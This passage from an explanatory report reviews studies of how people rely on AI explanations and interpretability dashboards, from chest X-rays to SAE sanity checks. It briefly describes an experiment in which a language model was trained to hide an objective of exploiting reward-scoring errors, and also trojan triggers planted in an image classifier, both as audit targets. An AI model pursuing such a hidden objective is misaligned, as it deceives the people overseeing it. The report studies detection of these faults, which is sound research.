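| AI answers that are wrong | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with probabilities | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.4% | 72.0% | 90% |
| 28% | 65.2% | 65.1% | 72% |
| 40% (as in the experiment) | 57.0% | 60.5% | 60% |

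The last column shows that people given probabilities do better than blind acceptance only when more than 39% of the AI's answers are wrong. For people given text, the threshold is 49%, and few organizations would deploy an AI with error rates that high.

The choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the detector is wrong 10% of the time, probabilities are better than text when leaving a wrong label in place does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as overruling a correct one. A magazine that would publicly accuse a writer of using AI might well put the ratio higher.

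This arithmetic assumes that people behave the same way however often the AI is wrong, which is unlikely. Someone who sees two errors in every ten answers has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in fifty. The 28% also depends on differences that could be due to chance. A designer shouldn't use it as a threshold, but the calculation shows why they need to know the detector's error rate before choosing a display.

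### Explanations in words

Text explanations did much better in the third experiment. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers again chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

| What students saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
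|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given the AI's own explanation were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

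One likely reason for the contrast with the puzzles is that a logic question and its explanation are both text. A reader can compare the explanation with the argument sentence by sentence, but has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of each of the four options, which may have made it easier to see when another option was better. Probabilities were less informative here than in the puzzles, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Since the task, the model and the style of explanation all changed, the experiments can't show which mattered.

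Explanations in words do not help with every verbal task. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor's message to a pupil was effective praise. GPT-4 suggested a label, which was right 80% of the time. On some screens it added a written reason, and on others it highlighted the words it considered good praise. The highlights looked much like those on the text detector's screen, but they came from GPT-4's own account of its decision, not from a measurement of its internal workings.

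Neither written reasons nor highlights significantly improved accuracy. Written reasons made tutors more likely to follow wrong labels, while highlights had no clear effect. Tutors agreed with 66% of the wrong labels when they saw only the label, 75% when they also saw a reason, and 65% when they also saw highlights. Tutors who saw no label made the same mistakes 52% of the time, so many of these mistakes would have happened without the AI. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a message when they saw only the label, and 10 to 11 seconds when they also saw a reason or highlights.

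### Heatmaps in medicine

Medical researchers have run the largest tests of heatmaps, using participants who know their subject. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants into two groups. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Both groups saw an AI's predictions, and one group also saw heatmaps. Half of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

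| AI shown | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, far more than they gained with the standard model. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps might have reversed more than half of the loss or slightly increased it.

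The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps made this bias visible by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. They surely knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, but they may not have known that highlighting elsewhere was a reason to doubt the prediction. Similarly, in the weather-map experiments, emphasising the right part of the map did not help people who had not learned what it meant.

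A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a related trial in 2024 with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI suggested.

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, and those who saw a typical case were right 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these numbers put the break-even point at 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 2.5) = 75%, which is very different from the one for the puzzles. Boxes would be the better choice unless more than three-quarters of the advice was wrong.

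The boxes may have worked by making physicians less careful. Physicians who saw them spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with 23 for those who saw the other type of explanation, and agreed with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". The physicians did not rate either type of explanation as significantly more useful, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect. The trial had no group without explanations, and radiologists had prepared the boxes to imitate a good system, so it can't show whether a real heatmap is better than none.

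Heatmaps lowered accuracy in a more recent experiment. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and radiography students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's heatmap, and again after seeing its diagnosis. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, average accuracy was 65.9% at first, 57.6% after the heatmap and 72.4% after the diagnosis. After the heatmap, students' accuracy fell by nearly 13 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by about 4.

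A heatmap without a diagnosis is ambiguous, because the viewer can't tell whether the coloured area led the AI towards "abnormal" or "normal". This ambiguity may explain the drop. The conditions were also very different from clinical practice. Each participant was assigned only three examinations from a pool of 21, the AI was right on just 12 of the 21, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone.

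Other trials found little effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

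Experience protects people from wrong advice in some tasks more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's marks. When the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a mammography experiment that used suggested ratings instead of heatmaps. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

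*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment that compared how radiologists performed with different styles of explanation from a language model. They did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes radiologists who used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them check the individual lesions the AI had found, but not how it used those lesions to assign a stage. The text detector's highlights also don't show whether the highlighted words are good evidence of AI writing.

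### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, whereas psychologists often attribute overreliance to habits of quick, intuitive thinking. An explanation that takes as long to check as doing the task saves no effort, so people have little reason to use it. This could explain why so many results have been disappointing.

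In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits from a maze was the true one. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, showing the AI's route as a line made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, the line reduced overreliance because following it was far easier than solving the maze. When the researchers gave the route in words instead ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

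In the most extreme version, the line changed colour where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was small and the test exploratory, but the result suggests that people will reject an AI's answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

Several of the other results fit this argument. Judging a line of praise took 6 seconds, so an explanation that took another 5 could hardly save effort. The visual puzzles were hard, but neither a heatmap nor a paragraph about shapes made an answer much easier to check. A good explanation of a logic question did make the answer much easier to check.

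A simplified version of the argument gives a rule for when a check is worth an overseer's time:

share of wrong answers × chance that the check reveals the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 10% of the detector's labels are wrong, checking the cards reveals 70% of those errors, and each uncorrected error creates 30 minutes of work for the magazine. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 30 = 2.1 minutes. Reading one line about accuracy on each of five cards is worthwhile because it takes less than half a minute. Reading 12 example passages for each card takes about four minutes, which is worthwhile only if something has already made the editor suspicious. This calculation leaves out the correct labels that she might overrule by mistake, which would make checking less worthwhile.

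Dashboard explanations are weaker evidence of a wrong answer than the maze routes were. If a route crosses a wall, the answer must be wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bones shows only that the model had a bad reason for its answer, and a patient over 80 may still have pneumonia. The simulated AI's route also always accurately explained its answer, whereas a heatmap or attribution graph may misrepresent the model.

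The editor can check some of the detector's reasons, even though she cannot verify who wrote a submission. If the top card reads "numbered headings", the screen could display the magazine's guideline asking for them next to the card. She could read it in seconds, and it would be more informative than a longer description of the feature.

### A floor plan against a view through walls

An experiment with two kinds of map supports the idea that reliance depends on how easily people can judge the options for themselves. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, first released in 2025, put 32 people in a real two-floor building wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets. Participants had 20 seconds to choose which of four imaginary coffee machines would get them a cup soonest. The time depended on the walking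 distance and the queue:

time in seconds = distance in metres + 15 × number of people in the queue

A machine 60 metres away with one person waiting would take 75 seconds, and one 20 metres away with four people waiting would take 80.

In half of the trials, the headset showed a minimap, a flat plan of each floor. In the other half, it showed an "X-ray" view, in which life-sized rooms, machines and queues appeared through the walls. The researchers expected the X-ray view to work better because people would not have to match a plan to the space around them. In half of the trials with each display, an AI also suggested a machine. Out of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were mediocre and one was the worst.

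| Measure | Minimap | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI (best choice 1, mediocre 0.5, worst 0) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Poor suggestions accepted, per eight trials | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Good suggestions rejected, per eight trials | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| Average response time with AI | 12.1 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

With the X-ray view, people accepted about twice as many poor suggestions and rejected about twice as many good ones, but they were no less confident in their choices. Interviews suggested that they made these mistakes because figures in the queues overlapped, which made them hard to count, and because a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long. Some participants also said that suggestions in the lifelike view seemed more trustworthy, much as users of Navy and weather maps placed too much faith in realistic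 displays.

The X-ray view did have one advantage over the minimap. Participants made fewer mistakes when they had to point to the machine they had chosen, so it might be the better display for someone who has to walk to the machine.

The AI gave no explanations in this experiment, so the difference came entirely from how the display presented the facts about the machines. For the magazine editor, the equivalent facts include the submission and the writer's earlier work. A dashboard that fills the screen with feature cards and pushes the text into a corner could increase her reliance on the detector, even if the cards are well designed.

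### Making people think first

With the minimap, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually made their own choice before consulting the AI. With the X-ray view, many started from the AI's suggestion. Other researchers have tried to force people to think for themselves first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested what they call cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait before they can see an AI's explanation.

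According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but also on correct ones, so the benefit again depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose that making editors decide first raises the share of wrong labels they correct from 20% to 40%, but lowers the share of correct labels they accept from 95% to 90%. Their overall accuracy improves only if more than 5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20% of the labels are wrong. Participants also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so overseers may resist the rule or find ways around it.

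Asking people to look at a case before they see the AI's advice may not protect them from wrong advice unless they also commit to an answer. In the Johns Hopkins trial, physicians viewed each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not have to record a diagnosis, and they were right only about a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong. Rainey and colleagues had radiographers and students record an answer first, and their accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 57.5% when the AI was wrong. The tasks and participants differed too much between the studies to prove that recording an answer protects people, but this would be easy to test on a dashboard.

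Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In the staged puzzle experiment, students who had rated their confidence at 1 switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time, while those who had rated it at 5 switched 35.9% of the time. Holding firm helps when confident people tend to be right, but does harm when they are wrong and the AI could have corrected them.

One way to limit this drawback is to ask for independent judgement only when the AI's confidence appears low. Cohen and colleagues applied such a rule to the results of the puzzle experiment, using the AI's answer when its top probability exceeded the second by more than 10 percentage points and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students' answers and 60% for the AI's. This calculation reused existing answers, and the rule has not yet been tested with people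 working under it. The rule would also fail on the logic questions, where the AI often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

The detector's screen could hide the label until the editor has recorded her own view in three cases: when the score is close to the cutoff, when a compulsory card applies, and when the submission is one of a few chosen at random to catch confident errors. If recording a view takes five minutes, doing so for all 40 of her daily submissions would take more than three hours, compared with 40 minutes for eight of them.

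## What user studies of displays of model internals have found

Researchers have often tested heatmaps and written explanations on people, but only a few have shown measurements of a model's activations to anyone outside the field. Their studies measure trust, correct decisions, and comprehension. Comprehension here means whether people read the display correctly, not how well they think they understand it.

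Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it enables that people would not otherwise have made. Most studies so far report on trust and comprehension instead, and the few that score a decision use specialised tasks.

### How Neural Transparency scores a chatbot

The wedge chart in *Neural Transparency* covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic. To find the direction for empathy, Karny and colleagues had a language model write five pairs of instructions. In each pair, one instruction asked for empathy and the other for detachment. The model also wrote 40 questions about situations, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small version of Meta's open model, answered every question under every instruction, which produced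 400 answers. The researchers dropped answers that did not show the intended trait, averaged the activations on each side and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average for empathetic answers − average for unempathetic answers

When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the system takes the activations a at the last token and measures how far they point along v:

score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖

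Here a · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The real lists have thousands of numbers, but if v were just (3, 4) and a were (2, 1), the length of v would be 5 and the score would be (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. The system then divides this score by the most extreme score the researchers could produce. If that was 4, the "empathetic" wedge gets a length of 0.5. A negative score would lengthen the "unempathetic" wedge instead, so at most eight of the 16 wedges can have any length at once.

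To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write 25 sets of instructions per trait, asking for the trait at strengths from 1 to 5. The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested strength accounts for.

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociability, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

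About two-thirds of the variation in the hallucination score came from something other than the requested strength. The chart still draws the hallucination wedge like all the others, and the pop-up gives an equally exact percentage. Nautical charts, by contrast, grade the reliability of the surveys behind their depths. The hallucination score is the weakest measurement here, but users have good reason to check it, because a chatbot that invents facts could harm someone who turns to it for support. Karny and colleagues already had the R² values, so they could have hatched the wedge or printed a grade beside it.

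Even a high R² shows only that a score follows the wording of the instructions, not that the chatbot will behave as the score suggests. The researchers also noticed that shorter instructions produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A user who shortens her instructions may therefore see the wedges grow and conclude that she has changed the chatbot's character.

### Trust in a chatbot and changes to its design

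Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot that gives emotional support. Participants wrote its instructions, then had ten minutes to chat with it and could go back and revise the instructions. Before chatting, 42 participants chosen at random saw the wedge chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions.

| Average | Without chart | With chart |
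|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Trust after chatting (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.042). The two groups' finished chatbots also had similar trait scores. People who saw the chart nonetheless rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and most wanted to use it again.

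The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. The group that saw the chart had already reported slightly higher trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also compared the groups on ten questionnaire measures. If the groups did not differ on any of them and the measures were unrelated, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The measures overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but a single p-value of 0.042 is still weak evidence. The study also did not check whether people who trusted their chatbots more had better chatbots.

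The lack of revisions may only mean that the chart gave participants little reason to change anything. Most asked for a kind, supportive chatbot and were happy with what they got, and the "toxic" wedge stayed at zero for everyone. Karny and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a task where users must avoid a dangerous trait, which would show whether people act on the chart when something is wrong.

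Before the chart appeared, all 80 participants predicted how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more honest, factual, encouraging and empathetic, and less sycophantic and less serious, than the scores indicated. The researchers conclude that users need displays like theirs.

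That conclusion assumes the scores are right, because the study compared people's predictions with the scores, not with the chatbots' later behavior. The score for "factual" comes from the hallucination measurement, which had an R² of 0.34, so some participants may have been closer to the truth than the chart was. Participants also gave a single answer from 0 to 10 for each pair of traits, and the researchers acknowledge that converting these answers to the chart's scale may have exaggerated the errors. The predictions did correlate with the scores, at 0.68 for empathy.

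Participants did not make new predictions after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether it improved their comprehension. They only rated their confidence in predicting unintended behaviour, and both groups gave similar ratings. One participant's comment hints at what the chart could do. The participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then received false information.

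TalkTuner, a dashboard released by Yida Chen and colleagues in 2024, uses a chatbot's activations to show its current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class. The estimates appear beside the conversation, and the user can change them to see how the answers change. In their study, people liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control and said the display helped them notice biased behaviour. These findings are mostly about users' experience, and someone who feels in control of a chatbot may still be unable to predict its answers.

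The estimates can also change on very little evidence. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard University, "Hi, how are you?" might be enough to shift the age estimate from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult", and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to "older adult". Anyone who looked only at the new category could mistake a guess for a well-supported estimate.

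### Whether newcomers understand what they see

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension with an exam. They began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens. This method takes a model's activations at each layer and lists the tokens the model would favour if it had to answer at that point. Researchers usually show the result as a heatmap of layers against the prompt's tokens.

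Ten of the 13 students said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps, and they struggled to connect the grid with the model's layers and tokens. They could still find interesting things. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably for "copilot", but did not know how to draw general conclusions from this. When asked about the method, some students said they trusted it because of conversations with the workshop's staff rather than anything in its output.

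The PatchLens interface keeps the grid but prints a readable token in every cell. It also lets users copy activations from one prompt into another, called activation patching, to test whether the model uses the information that the logit lens shows is present. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user drags a cell from the middle layers of a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto the Colosseum prompt, the answer becomes "Paris".

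In the main study, 61 people without a background in AI spent a session with either PatchLens (32 people) or Transformer Explainer (29 people), an interactive guide to how language models are built. They then answered 13 questions about how such models produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
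| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The exam results were inconclusive. The PatchLens group gave 1.22 fewer correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more, so PatchLens may have taught people noticeably less but is unlikely to have taught them much more. One question depended on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial does not use, and without that question the gap falls to 0.91. Neither group took an exam beforehand, so the study can't show how much either one learned.

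PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. Neither difference is conclusive, but together they are another reason not to rely on overseers' own reports of how well they understand a dashboard.

PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users differed most clearly in how many wrote their own prompts, a measure of exploration. The tools' designs explain part of this difference. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests trying one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. PatchLens users also tended to reuse the tutorial's questions with new content. For example, the tutorial used "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has access only to its prompt, and one participant wrote a version about a favourite kind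 of pet.

This reuse suggests a way to train an auditor. A tutorial that shows her how to suppress one feature and rerun the detector on ten texts gives her a test she can repeat with any feature she suspects. She also needs to know what it means when nothing changes. Lincroft and colleagues point out that when a patch leaves the answer unchanged, a researcher learns that the relevant information was somewhere else, but a beginner can't tell whether that is the reason or whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool was broken.

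Knowing more about how models work may not lead to better decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limitations did not make people less likely to accept its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore correct ones more often. They also cite a 2026 study in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses. The longer training may explain the better result, but the studies also differed in other ways.

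*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports high comprehension among eighteen computer science undergraduates who used a web application. The application showed a heatmap, a three-dimensional PCA plot, and a graph of features similar to an attribution graph, each with an explanation written by a language model. On nine multiple-choice questions, students new to language models averaged 95% and the most experienced averaged 100%.

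Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and infer that the application made the displays accessible to beginners. The data can't establish this, because nearly all participants answered almost every question correctly and no group answered without the explanations, so the questions may have been easy. The correlation was 0.30, and with 18 participants it would have had to reach about 0.47 to be significant. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which an overseer working alone could not do.

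The heatmap again gave people trouble, with a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. The PCA plot got a median of 5 for clarity, but that rating doesn't show that the plot placed the right points near each other. An automated check of the written explanations failed to verify 23 of their 204 claims about the heatmaps, about one in nine. The model that wrote the explanations also did some of the checking, so it may have missed other errors.

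### Finding faults that researchers have planted

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what people should find, so they can score decisions as well as opinions. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), researchers planted 12 faults, called trojans, in an image classifier by training it further on altered data. Each trojan makes the classifier give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears in the picture. Some triggers are small patches, some are visual styles applied to the whole image, and others are ordinary objects. Like many real faults, a trojan can go unnoticed on normal pictures.

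Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest to build tools that help online workers identify trojans. The entries set a new record on the 2023 benchmark, but the organisers still concluded that helping people to diagnose trojans reliably "remains challenging". An attractive display scores no better in this kind of test unless it helps people find more faults. The main limitation for oversight is that the classifier was known to contain trojans, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know whether a model has faults. A tool that helps her identify real faults might also lead her to report imaginary ones.

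In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to a real audit. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it, using a mixture of SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

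This is the best evidence here that people can use measurements of a model's internals to reach a correct conclusion about it. But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the internals, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't isolate the SAEs' contribution. The participants were also specialists with time to follow up their suspicions. Their success supports giving an auditor a tool for exploring features, but a designer can infer little from it about whether a few feature cards would help the magazine editor.

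### Dashboards that display test results

Two 2026 studies tested dashboards that show models' safety test results but not their internals. The studies are relevant to interpretability dashboards because both kinds of dashboard reduce many measurements to a few scores, and readers have to work out what those scores omit.

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built for staff at the bank BNP Paribas who review AI systems. It groups test results under requirements such as privacy and fairness, based on an interpretation of the EU AI Act. Ten employees used the raw result files to answer six questions about a model, then used the dashboard to answer six matching questions.

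| Question | Correct with raw files | Correct with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| How many requirements fall into each grade band? | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Which requirement is weakest? | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Which tests produced this score? | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| What are this requirement's score and confidence interval? | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| What did the model answer on this test? | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
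| How many tests were run? | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All questions | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

The dashboard helped readers most where it had already sorted the information. It was worse than the raw log for finding the number of tests, because it groups tests by requirement while the log lists them line by line. An overseer who can't easily count the tests may not notice how few support a score. Quériaux and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of tests one click away from the summary.

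The overall improvement from 45% to 70% probably overstates how much the dashboard helped. Everyone used the raw files first and could learn from them, and links on the question pages opened the relevant part of the dashboard. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, not the compliance staff the bank built it for. With so few people, only the improvement on grade bands remained significant after a correction for testing six kinds of question.

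Participants also overestimated how easy the dashboard was to use. On average, they rated it 4.11 out of 5 for launching a test run alone, but only five of the nine who tried succeeded on the first attempt.

The dashboard's summary gauge raises the same objection as the hallucination wedge. It combines four scores, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, gets 67 out of 100. Robustness makes up one-fifth of the weight, and a simple substitute for the proper test gave all four models a perfect score on it. Another fifth comes from a privacy scan of invented documents, which does not involve the model. Without these two scores, Mistral 7B would get 54. A more detailed table marks the robustness score as a substitute, but the gauge does not. The developers added that mark after a reviewer at the bank mistook a substitute score for a proper measurement.

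*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that grades 18 models on four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Users can switch between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which counts only its lowest result on each test item. Models with similar averages can have different worst-case scores. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50.

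The researchers let 21 volunteers explore the dashboard and asked how much they agreed with 13 statements about it. Twenty agreed that they understood what a score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent. Twelve said they could distinguish a missing measurement from a poor result.

These answers measure how well people thought they understood the scores, whereas the questions about VERA had right answers. If the volunteers overestimated their understanding of a score as VERA's users overestimated their ability to launch a test, fewer than 20 of them could have explained it correctly. The low figure for understanding what a score leaves out is harder to dismiss, because the volunteers had no obvious reason to understate their understanding. A dashboard could state the main omission directly below each score, so readers would not have to look for a separate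 page on limitations. Neither study asked anyone to approve or reject a model, so it is unknown whether understanding the scores better would have led to better decisions.

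## Testing a dashboard before overseers depend on it

A dashboard needs three kinds of test. The designer first checks that the display depends on the model, and then that changing a displayed feature changes the model's output as the display implies. These two checks need only a computer. The third test involves paying people to try the dashboard, and there is little point in doing that if it has failed either check.

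### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps for image classifiers with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the outlines, so the researchers devised two tests.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of the heatmaps used to explain a classifier's decisions. The first replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redraws the heatmap at each stage. The second shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new classifier until it has memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that stays the same after either change can't explain what the original classifier learned.

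Two common methods, gradients and GradCAM, passed because their heatmaps changed substantially when the model's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed, even when every layer was random.

With another method, integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the original photograph after the researchers had randomised several layers. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when they ignored minus signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A dashboard that removes minus signs would therefore hide most of the evidence that the model had changed.

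*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can depend on how researchers randomise the weights, so a designer should try more than one method. For the text detector, she could randomise the underlying language model's weights, rebuild the feature cards for 100 submissions, and ask a colleague to guess which set came from the original model. If the colleague can't tell, the cards look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

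### Comparing SAE features with random ones

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored the features' automatic labels. The scores were similar in many settings. One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of the text it processes, so an SAE can still find features for single words. However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models responded to only one or a few.

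In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. In their strictest versions, either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights throughout training. In a looser, "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction could move, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

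| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because the close matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets an SAE learn up to 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²), and the encoder was trained without restriction. With a fully frozen decoder, the explained share fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The comparison shows that standard scores barely distinguish a partly trained SAE from a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict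 against SAEs.

The test on synthetic data is more worrying for an auditor, who may be looking for a rare feature, because the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The data contained 3,200 known features of varying frequency. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

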